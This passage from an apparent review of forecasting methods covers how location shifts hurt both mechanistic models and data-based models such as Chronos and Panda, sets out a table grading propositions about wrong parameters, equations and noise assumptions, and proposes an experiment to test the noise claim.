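Other changes harm forecasts less. If a series varies around zero and only the speed at which it returns to zero changes, forecasts do not become too high or too low on average, although their errors may grow. Clements and Hendry note that such changes are hard to detect. They can still matter a great deal to someone who uses the model to choose a policy rather than to forecast.

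Location shifts affect both knowledge-based and data-based methods. After the ducks lose habitat, the logistic model keeps pulling its forecasts towards the old population level, and analog forecasts find their closest matches in the years before the loss. Zhang and Gilpin found that Chronos became steadily less accurate as they made each series drift further from its earlier behaviour, which left fewer useful patterns to copy. Panda's training data excluded systems that failed tests for stable long-run behaviour, so Panda had little opportunity to learn about such shifts.

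A knowledge-based forecaster has one possible advantage. Someone who knows that a wetland has dried up can change the duck model before the next count, whereas a method that learns only from counts has to wait for it. But this requires knowing about the change and having an equation that correctly describes its effect.

### How far each proposition extends

Bornn and colleagues' claim about wrong knowledge groups several kinds of mistake together. The evidence differs between them, so the table lists mistakes about parameters, equations and noise separately.

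| Proposition | Verdict | Main evidence or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Correct knowledge wins | Supported in simulations | The parameters must also be nearly right, or the data must identify them |
| Wrong parameters lose to data | Conditional | The filter must be unable to correct them from the record |
| Wrong equations lose to ample data | Conditional | Approximate equations won for meningococcal disease and often for beetles, but the records were short |
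| Wrong noise assumptions lose to ample data | Untested beyond the Lorenz study | None of the later comparisons varied the noise assumptions alone |
| Short records favour built-in assumptions | Supported | The assumptions can come from physics, other series or a preference for small weights |
| The best method depends on the horizon | Conditional | Rankings changed for simulated outbreaks and chaotic systems, but not for meningococcal disease |

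The conclusion about wrong equations is conditional because none of the field studies compared a data-based method using a very long record with a mechanistic model of the same process. Long records were available for volatility, but Brini's econometric models also learned from data.

To test the noise claim directly, one could give a filter the correct equations and parameters and vary only the size and shape of the noise it assumes. A data-based method would forecast the same series from records of several lengths. Running this test on a stable system and a chaotic one would show whether wrong noise assumptions alone can make the filter less accurate than the data-based method, and how much historical data the data-based method needs to overtake it.
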